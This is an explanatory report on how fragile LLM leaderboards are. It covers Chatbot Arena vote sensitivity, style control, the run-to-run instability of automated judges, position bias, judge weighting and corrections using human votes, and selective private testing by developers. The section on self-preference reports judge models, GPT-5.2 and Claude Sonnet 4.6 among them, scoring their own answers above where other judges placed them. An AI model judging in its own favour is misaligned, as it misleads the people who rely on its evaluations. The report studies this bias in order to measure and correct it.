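Adding selected votes was more useful for measuring the models than for changing their order. Adding 25 votes, mainly between models with uncertain scores, reduced a measure of total uncertainty in the Chatbot Arena scores by about 1%, although these votes were only 0.04% of the total. An arena could use the same calculation to decide which models to pair next.

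### Removing a whole model

Deleting a model also deletes all its votes, which contain information about its opponents. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used their method to find the model in each archive whose deletion would disturb the ranking most. Deleting that model from Chatbot Arena removed 6.2% of the votes. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed places, one of them by ten places. Tau fell by 0.03, so about 29 pairs of models changed order.

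The number of votes lost by deleting a competitor was a poor predictor of how much the ranking of the others changed. Deleting one basketball team removed only 0.5% of the games, but 27 other teams moved, one by 13 places. In MT-Bench, deleting one model removed 30% of the votes and left the order of the other five unchanged. The best predictor was how well connected the deleted competitor was to the others. If two models have rarely been compared directly, their relative scores depend heavily on the opponents they share.

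If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, deleting a competitor would make the remaining scores less precise but not shift them in any particular direction. Some of the movement is therefore expected when closely ranked language models lose data. The rest could come from pairs that Bradley-Terry predicts badly, such as two versions of the same language model. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

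Retiring a model from Arena disrupts the rankings less than these deletions suggest, because Arena still counts the model's old votes after removing it from the leaderboard.

### What the check adds to a confidence interval

The data-dropping check finds the votes in one existing sample whose removal would most change the ranking. Exactly those votes would not go missing by chance, so the check, unlike a confidence interval, does not measure sampling error.

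The check can, however, show how much bad data it would take to change a result. Suppose Arena's filters have missed 500 careless or dishonest votes involving the top two models, and removing 30 votes would change their order. The bad votes could then have decided first place, although they would need to favor one model consistently, because errors in both directions mostly cancel. An ordinary interval doesn't show this because, unlike the check, it is only valid if the votes are a fair sample.

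The check also lists the votes to inspect. If most of them came from one person or one repeated prompt, the platform would have reason to look for a fault in its data. If they came from many unconnected people, it is more likely that the models are close.

A single vote is much less able to dominate arena scores than a billionaire's income is to dominate a town's average, because y − p is always between −1 and 1. The number of votes that must be removed to reverse the order of two models therefore depends mostly on the gap between their scores and how many votes they have. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, as reversals took fewer removals when scores were closer.

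The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the senior author of the data-dropping study. She argues that if first place depends on two or three votes out of tens of thousands, one can't assume that the leader will consistently outperform the other models when deployed. She is right, but an interval on the gap between the two GPT-4 versions would have led to the same conclusion.

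### Careless and dishonest votes

Some of Arena's voters may click without reading the answers. Zhao and colleagues examined this in a 2025 case study of three models. As Huang and colleagues report, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

If random votes are spread evenly, they pull every win rate towards 50%. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes. If a tenth of the votes are random, it wins 62.6%, and its lead shrinks to about 90 points. All the scores move closer together without favoring any model, so changes in order come from chance. An arena can compensate by collecting about 23% more votes. Close models can still swap places easily, and in the November text table, a difference of five places near the top is only about 12 points on average.

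Careless votes do more harm when they are spread unevenly across models. Suppose two equally good models would each win 64% of careful votes against the same opponents, but a fifth of the votes on one of them are random, perhaps because its launch attracted many casual visitors. That model will win only 61.2% and score about 21 points lower than the other. More votes from the same visitors would not remove this false gap and would make it look more certain.

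In September 2025, Arena added a filter for anomalous voting patterns, meant to catch people who choose arbitrarily. But the filter needs several votes from the same person to detect a pattern, so if most people still vote only a few times, it will miss much of the careless voting.

Coordinated voting can also push a chosen model up or down the table. Arena's defences include hiding model names and filtering votes.

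### Adjusting for style

A vote can be careful and honest but still reward length or formatting more than accuracy. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a way to adjust Arena's scores for this, called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance that A beats B becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

The z values compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The γ values, which the fit estimates from the votes, measure how much each difference matters to voters. For length, LMSYS starts from

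(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

then rescales the result so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost the same length by this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets an advantage of about 43 points. Against an equally good model, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

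The adjustment moved several models a long way. The table shows their overall ranks, in which models could tie.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

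ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own results the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

The choice of which features to adjust for affects the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro rises with an adjustment for length, falls with one for formatting, and stays in the same place with both. A confidence interval on any one version of its score doesn't include the uncertainty from this choice.

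A more basic problem is that length and quality are related. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and more useful. Suppose model A leads model B by 30 points and A's answers are typically one unit longer. Style control would subtract about 43 points and put A 13 points behind. This correction is reasonable if the extra text is padding, but it penalises A for being helpful if the text contains steps that users need. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational, and it planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. Such trials could show voters longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content.

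Style control is now part of Arena's method. It is listed in Arena's FAQ as a feature of the ranking model, and the code for it is in Arena-Rank. In August 2025 Arena switched the search table to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default because it had found that style affects votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was the default for at least some other tables. Arena also publishes style-controlled text scores for download, but these have not always matched the website. On Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on the site but missing from the download. An Arena maintainer then added it by hand.

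Other platforms adjust for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also controls for how long each answer takes to load. Without this control, a fast model could gain votes for its speed, which matters to someone chatting with it but not to a company that processes documents overnight.

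## Repeating and replacing the automated judge

A benchmark can have an automated judge evaluate the same answers again with no memory of its first verdicts, which an arena cannot do with its visitors. It can also give those answers to a different judge. Developers usually try to make verdicts reproducible by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero, so that it chooses the most likely next word instead of picking partly at random. Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that the verdicts still change from run to run.

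Ten language models answered the prompts of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench once. Each of four judges then assessed the stored answers ten times. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges compared each answer with the reference on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and scored it out of ten on MT-Bench. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval, so it has no results there.

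### Ten identical runs

The flip rate measures how often two identical runs disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If a judge prefers the candidate's answer in seven runs and the reference answer in three, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs, so the flip rate for that item is 47%. If one run differs from the other nine, the flip rate is 20%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss. The average over all items is the judge's flip rate on the benchmark.

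| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

MT-Bench has no reference answers, so its column instead shows how often two runs disagree about which of two models scored higher on a question. It covers only the first part of each two-part question, because the judges saw the second part without the first and were less consistent on it.

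Most verdicts never changed between runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the items. On the other 12.5%, its flip rate was about 40%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. The other judges had flip rates of 34% to 40% on the items where their verdicts changed. The judges differed mainly in how many such items they had. Haiku's verdicts changed on only about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard items.

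Ayyagari did not identify the cause. Earlier research suggests that rounding errors vary with how many requests a server processes together, and that some models send a request through different parts of the network depending on the other requests in the batch. The cloud platform may also have reused stored verdicts, which would make the measured flip rates too low. If it reused them more often for Haiku, part of Haiku's apparent consistency came from the platform.

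### How much the ranking moves

With Gemini as the judge, the same model came first in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the top three and top five also contained the same models each time. A short calculation shows why. For a verdict that is either a win or a loss, the variance between runs is half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini on Arena-Hard. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of a model's win rate from this source is

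√(0.025/500) = 0.7 percentage points.

Run-to-run error is large enough to reorder only models that are almost tied. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons with the reference and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%. The run-to-run error of the gap between them is about 0.8 points, so their order should reverse in roughly 36% of runs, and it reversed in four of the ten.

The two Sonnet judges were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs, because two models were almost exactly tied for fifth place. A low flip rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the same models stay above a given cut-off. But each judge ranked the same model first in every run.

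These runs all used the same prompts. Ayyagari used a two-level bootstrap to estimate how well a leaderboard with one run per prompt can separate neighbouring models. Each round drew prompts with replacement, using the same draw for all models, and then picked one of the ten runs at random for each prompt. A pair of neighbours counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 rounds. Ayyagari then repeated the procedure varying only the prompts, and again varying only the runs, to separate the two sources of error.

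| Benchmark | Judge | Only prompts vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

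Each figure is the number of unresolved pairs out of nine. Between 2 and 7 pairs were unresolved, and a perfectly consistent judge would have resolved at most one more. The exact numbers depend on how close these ten models are, and the two models in an unresolved pair may still differ.

The judge's inconsistency adds so little because verdicts vary much more from prompt to prompt. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the variance of a single verdict is about 0.25, and Gemini's inconsistency accounts for a tenth of that. Its share of the variance is somewhat larger for the gap between two models, because using the same prompts for both cancels some of the variation between prompts but none of the judge's inconsistency.

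Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times. This measures the judge's inconsistency well but does little to make a ranking more precise. For a win rate near 50%, averaging five runs on the same prompts would reduce the standard error by about 4% for Gemini on Arena-Hard and 8% for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Judging five times as many prompts once each would take the same number of calls and reduce it by 55%.

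New answers to the same prompts may also be a better use of the budget. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times. The variance between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings. Ayyagari's candidates answered each prompt only once, so the experiment does not measure the variation between answers.

### Changing the judge

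Replacing the judge changed the Arena-Hard ranking more than rerunning the same judge usually did. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings from each pair of judges and, in brackets, how many of the 45 pairs of models were reversed.

| Judges compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 (3) | 0.87 (3) |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 (8) | 0.96 (1) |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 (13) | – |
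| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 (5) | 0.91 (2) |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 (10) | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 (5) | – |

By comparison, rankings from two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard had an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge, although the lowest tau for any pair of runs was 0.69. The lowest figure in the table, 0.42, has a p-value of 0.11 and is based on only ten models, so it is weak evidence for or against an association between those two rankings.

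The judges may have disagreed on Arena-Hard partly because Ayyagari limited the candidates' answers to 2,048 tokens. This cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and one judge may penalise an unfinished answer more than another does. The limit hardly affected AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed much more. But AlpacaEval also had fewer unresolved neighbours, so small differences between judges were less likely to change the order.

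Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They came from developers' product tiers, model generations, public leaderboards and, in two cases, Ayyagari's own expectations. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Only 8 held in every run with every judge that assessed them.

This is a demanding test, because adding a judge can only lower the count. By a looser standard, where the expected model had to win most of each judge's runs, 10 of the 15 held. The five that failed were more than occasional flips:

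| Expected order | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B | Arena-Hard | Held only with Gemini as the judge |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | Held with Gemini, split evenly with Haiku, failed in six of ten runs with each Sonnet judge |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval | Always failed with Haiku |
| Qwen3-235B above Qwen3-Next-80B | AlpacaEval | Always failed with every judge |
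| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B | AlpacaEval | Always failed with every judge |

The last result depends on answer length. Opus 4.5's answers were about 43% shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and the winner after adjusting for length varied with the judge and the adjustment method. The results for the two Qwen models stayed the same after adjustment, so it was probably wrong to expect the larger one to win.

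All four judges were released between March 2025 and February 2026 and ran on Google's cloud platform. Gemini had the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed. The flip rates therefore apply to these judges in this setting and may differ for newer judges or on other platforms.

### When a different scale becomes a different order

Judges also use different parts of the scale. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini gave an average score of 9.58 on MT-Bench, while Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. A harsher judge can change the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others.

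Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions and then score all the answers, including their own. They divide the variance of a model's average score into four parts:

S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1).

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of answers to each, and K the number of judges drawn from a panel of T. S is the variance between questions, G the variance between answers to one question, and J the variance between the judges' average scores for the model. R is the remaining noise. With one judge, the last term equals J, however many questions there are. That term accounted for more than 94% of the variance in this study.

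That figure differs from Ayyagari's finding that prompts matter most because the two studies measured different things. Ayyagari kept the judge fixed and examined which ranks could be told apart. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much a model's score would change with a judge drawn at random, and much of that change comes from the judge's harshness, which affects every model.

Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Four of the judges scored GPT-5.2 below Gemini 3 Flash by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash.

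Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges. With a budget of five judge calls per question, for example, each model answers every question five times, and a different judge scores each answer. Every judge then scores every model equally often, so differences in average harshness cancel. In random subsamples with this budget, the first-place model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time with a single judge, 27% when all five judges scored one answer, and 20% with rotation. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart on the full panel's average, which helps explain why first place changed so easily.

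Rankings on MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health, were more stable. Four of the five judges put the models in the same order. With the same budget, the top-ranked model changed in 20% of subsamples when a single judge was used and in none when judges were rotated. A detailed scoring guide may have left the judges less room for their own preferences, but the leading model was also further ahead.

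Rotation can't remove a preference that the whole panel shares. The judge's instructions also affect scores, but in the multilingual study *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting strategy did. Strategies also affected judges differently, so an instruction that improves one judge may not improve another.

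### Self-preference and position bias

A model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounts for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. A rougher version of this comparison, using the average MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues, gives the following ranks.

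| Model | Average rank from the other four judges | Rank from itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | Tied for 1 |

All five models ranked themselves higher than the other models ranked them, but only GPT-5.2 and Qwen did so by two places or more. Qwen's result is hard to interpret because Qwen gave all five models scores within 0.15 points of each other. The other judges gave the models scores that were much further apart, so Qwen may be poor at telling good answers from bad ones as well as biased towards its own.

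A judge's preference for its own answers changes a ranking only when the models' scores are close enough. As a judge on MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2, a much larger lead than any other judge gave it. But three of the other four judges also ranked Claude first, so the bias made little difference to its rank.

A judge from the same company as the model it scores can cause a similar problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every multimodal model it tested as a judge. Among models built on Qwen, the judge also favored a different model in 9 of 12 pairings. Preventing models from judging their own answers may therefore not be enough to avoid this bias.

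Position bias, a judge's preference for the first or second answer regardless of content, can also change ranks. Suppose model X clearly beats the reference on half the prompts and clearly loses on the rest. Model Y clearly wins on 40%, clearly loses on 30% and roughly ties on the other 30%. An impartial judge would give X a win rate of 50% and Y 55%. If the reference always comes first and the judge picks the first answer when the two are close, Y's win rate falls to 40%. X now ranks above Y, even though both models' answers were always shown second.

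Judging each pair in both orders restores Y's 55%. Ayyagari did this only in a small pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite, and the same model won in both orders. The main experiment always put the reference first, so it could not detect an order effect among models of similar quality.

Repeating a judge's verdicts won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges by showing them each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Yet Qwen was one of the most consistent judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5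 points.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that averaging more repeated verdicts reduced the variance but left some bias.

### Which judge is best depends on the test

Using the judge that agrees best with people may not avoid these problems, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge that does well on one test may do poorly on another. MT-Bench compares judges' choices with experts' preferences, while JudgeBench checks whether judges pick the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places on both tests, and Gemini also came first on a third, RewardBench.

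They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, where neighbouring ranks were only 0.006 apart on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of one kappa is about 0.014, so many of the MT-Bench ranks are uncertain. The differences on JudgeBench are clearer. Llama was 0.03 ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench but 0.37 behind on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 350 items.

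Judges look better when agreement is measured as a plain percentage than as kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9% of the experts' verdicts on MT-Bench but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement. However, if the three verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would reduce 84.9% agreement to a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out.

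Harder questions can also make position bias worse. When the order of the two answers was swapped, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of items in the harder JudgeBench. The median across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. Good agreement on everyday prompts may not carry over to harder ones, so a developer who wants to rank models on difficult maths should check the judge on difficult maths.

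A panel of judges is not necessarily accurate either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compared the majority verdict of 17 judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena and found the majority wrong on 34% of items. If each judge were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 10%. Shared mistakes could explain the higher error rate, since many judges were trained on similar data. Some of the error must also come from the human votes, because no panel can predict a vote between two equally good answers.

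### Giving better judges more weight

When several judges take part, a ranking can give more weight to those that distinguish best between models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that judge k prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(θA − θB)).

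The θ values are the models' strengths, as before, and γₖ measures how sensitive judge k is to differences in strength. In one experiment, the estimated γ was 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. If A is stronger than B by 0.5, the first judge prefers A 85% of the time and the second 51%. The second judge's verdicts are almost random, so they have little influence on the fit.

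The procedure estimates all the θ and γ values together. Doubling every γ and halving every difference in strength would give the same predictions, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the γ values to multiply to 1. The procedure doesn't need an answer key, because a judge gets a high γ if its verdicts agree with the ranking that best explains all the judges' verdicts.

In simulations, the 95% intervals from this model contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats all judges as equal, did worse, and its coverage fell as the number of comparisons grew, because more data narrow its intervals without removing a persistent error in its estimates. If that error is 0.1 for some score, an interval of ±0.2 would contain the true score about 83% of the time. With four times the data, the interval narrows to ±0.1 and coverage falls to 50%,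 and with 16 times the data, coverage falls to 2.5%.

These errors don't necessarily put the models in the wrong order. In the simulations, every judge was equally likely to receive every pair, so with enough data the stronger model still wins more often overall. The ordinary fit therefore ranks the models correctly, although it distorts the gaps between them. The order is more likely to be wrong when some judges see certain models more often than other judges do.

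When ten language models judged 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked first with the weights and third without them. The weighted ranking was also closer to the one from human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.996 instead of 0.970. But GPT-4's weighted lead over Claude v1 was only 0.003, too small to establish which is better when the interval on each score was about ±0.21.

Xu and colleagues also tested a panel of six weaker and two stronger judges. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference came from the weighted model fitted to all the data, which gave the weighted method an advantage.

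The method assumes that each judge has the same γ for every kind of task and that judges make independent errors. Llama's fall from fifth to twentieth place makes the first assumption doubtful, and judges from the same family probably violate the second. The weights depend on agreement with the panel, which is the same as accuracy only if the panel is mostly right. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the fitted ranking will favor them too, and a judge that ignores length may receive a low weight.

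### Correcting a judge with human votes

A small sample of human votes can correct errors that every automated judge shares. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, start with a judge's verdicts on a large set of comparisons and add human votes on a small set that the judge has also assessed. In its simplest form, the corrected win rate is

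judge's win rate on the large set − (judge's win rate on the small set − human win rate on the small set).

Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 62% on the large set. On the small set, the judge gives it 60% and people give it 54%. The judge overrates this model by about 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 56%. Each model gets its own correction, so the method can remove the judge's self-preference as well as its general harshness.

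The full method multiplies both of the judge's win rates by a weight between 0 and 1, so a poor judge counts for less. With the best weight and unlimited automated verdicts, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times the variance from human votes alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and automated verdicts. Adding the judge is then equivalent to collecting a third more human votes if the correlation is 0.5, and more than five times as many if it is 0.9. An automated judge therefore saves little human effort unless it agrees closely with people on individual comparisons.

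Chatzi and colleagues turn the corrected win rates into a rank interval for each model by counting how many others are clearly better or worse. For 12 models and 95% coverage, they treat two models as different only if their win rates differ by more than 4.6 standard errors. With this threshold, all the intervals are correct at the same time in at least 95% of large samples. The rule is cautious, since dividing the 5% error rate among the 66 pairs would require a gap of only 3.4 standard errors.

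They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes and compared its results with the ranking from 6,336 human votes. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the human ranking for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After a correction based on 990 human votes, it differed for 3. GPT-4 alone also gave narrower rank intervals, even though its ranks were more often wrong. Corrections using GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus balanced precision and accuracy better than the 990 human votes alone, but corrections using GPT-3.5 did not.

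The guarantee holds however good or bad the judge is, provided the human-labelled comparisons are a random sample from the same source as the rest. If people label only the easy prompts, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. The method also assumes that people vote honestly, and its results will reflect any preference they have for long or well-formatted answers.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use human labels to estimate how often a single model fails. Let f be its true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge detects, and u the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The judge will report a failure rate of

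q = t × f + u × (1 − f).

Suppose 10% of responses are failures (f), and the judge flags 80% of the failures (t) and 10% of the other responses (u). It then flags 17% of all responses (q). If t and u are known, f can be recovered as (q − u)/(t − u). Mistakes about u matter most when failures are rare. In this example, using 5% for u would give an estimated failure rate of 16% instead of 10%.

Shen and colleagues estimate f, t and u together by maximum likelihood. With m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of failures and passes among the answers that only the judge has labelled, those answers contribute

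m₁ log q + m₀ log(1 − q)

to the log-likelihood. Each answer that a person has also labelled adds the log of the probability of its two labels. If both the person and the judge call it a failure, for example, that probability is f × t.

With few human labels, the estimates of t and u can be very inaccurate. The method therefore restricts each to a range, normally a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without such limits. Allowing the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence increased the reduction to about 30% when human labels were scarce.

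The method introduces a small bias to reduce variance, which is worthwhile only if the ranges are roughly right. A fixed range that excludes the true value causes an error that more data can't remove. Ranges calculated from the data narrow as human labels accumulate, but the proofs don't cover ranges of this kind. The method also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on answers with and without human labels.

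For a ranking, the main concern is whether the judge's error rates vary between models. If t and u are the same for every model, and t is larger than u, the model with the higher true failure rate also has the higher reported one, so the correction changes the rates but not the order. But suppose two models both fail 10% of the time, and the judge detects 80% of each model's failures but wrongly rejects 10% of one model's good answers and 5% of the other's. Their reported failure rates will be 17% and 12.5%. Only human labels on both models' answers would show that this gap came from the judge.

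## Which models are submitted and which scores are published

A developer who tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score can climb a ranking even if every vote is honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies were doing this on Arena, and that they received far more of its data than their competitors did. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and began the study after its experience there. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company behind Arena, rejected several of the claims but promised to change some of its rules.

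### How many models companies tested in private

Arena excludes private tests from its published data, so Singh and colleagues had to find them by using the site. From January to March 2025, their program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, in which it asked the models what they were and who had trained them. Arena's identity filter discards such battles, and the program voted only for ties as a further precaution.

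"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in the main arena, and another 16 from Meta in the arena for images. Meta released Llama 4 soon afterwards. The startup Reka had one private model, and academic labs had none.

A model's answer about which company made it can be wrong. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, gave answers naming OpenAI or Google. Seven of the 27 Meta models, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, produced only 18 identifying answers in total. The program probably also missed some models, since it found six from Cohere while LMArena counted nine over a somewhat longer period. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 Meta models.

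Singh and colleagues could count the private models but not see their scores, so they estimated the benefit of private testing from simulations and a small experiment.

### How far the best of several scores overstates a model

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model and publishes the highest score. Each copy's score is the model's true strength plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all N errors are below x is

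F(x)^N.

The average size of the largest error follows from this formula. The table is based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, with a standard error of about 347/√n points for n votes.

| Identical copies tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | In points, 3,000 votes each | In points, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
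| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of copies. Going from 10 to 50 copies adds less than 5 points when each copy gets 3,000 votes, while cutting the votes per copy from 3,000 to 1,000 raises the bias by 73% for any number of copies.

Singh and colleagues give a much larger figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. LMArena replied that this number came from a simulation unrelated to Arena's votes. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution centred on 1,200, with a standard deviation the researchers chose, so its results are not evidence of how much any company gained. A gain of 100 points from ten draws requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The revised paper also describes the same simulation as showing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of only 27.

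LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7* (2025), LMArena's technical note on the dispute, describes this as an order of magnitude smaller than claimed. The estimate is credible even though it is lower than the 14.3 points in the table, because the table ignores ties, which make scores less variable. If 35% of votes were ties, the expected bias would fall to 11.5 points.

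The researchers answered in an appendix to the revised paper, which uses the same standard error of 6.34 points for 3,000 votes and estimates the bias from 50 identical variants at 17.7 points. This estimate is too high because the appendix multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that gives 2.80 for 50 variants instead of the correct 2.25. With the correct factor, the two sides are only a few points apart on the effect of luck. LMArena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in the November 2026 text table.

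Cohere also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped (about ±27 and ±20 points).

Both sides are right about this experiment. With intervals that wide, the gap has a standard error of about 17 points, and two identical models would differ by 14 points on average, so the result is ordinary noise. But that noise was enough to separate two copies of one model by several places, and a developer allowed to publish either score would have chosen the higher one.

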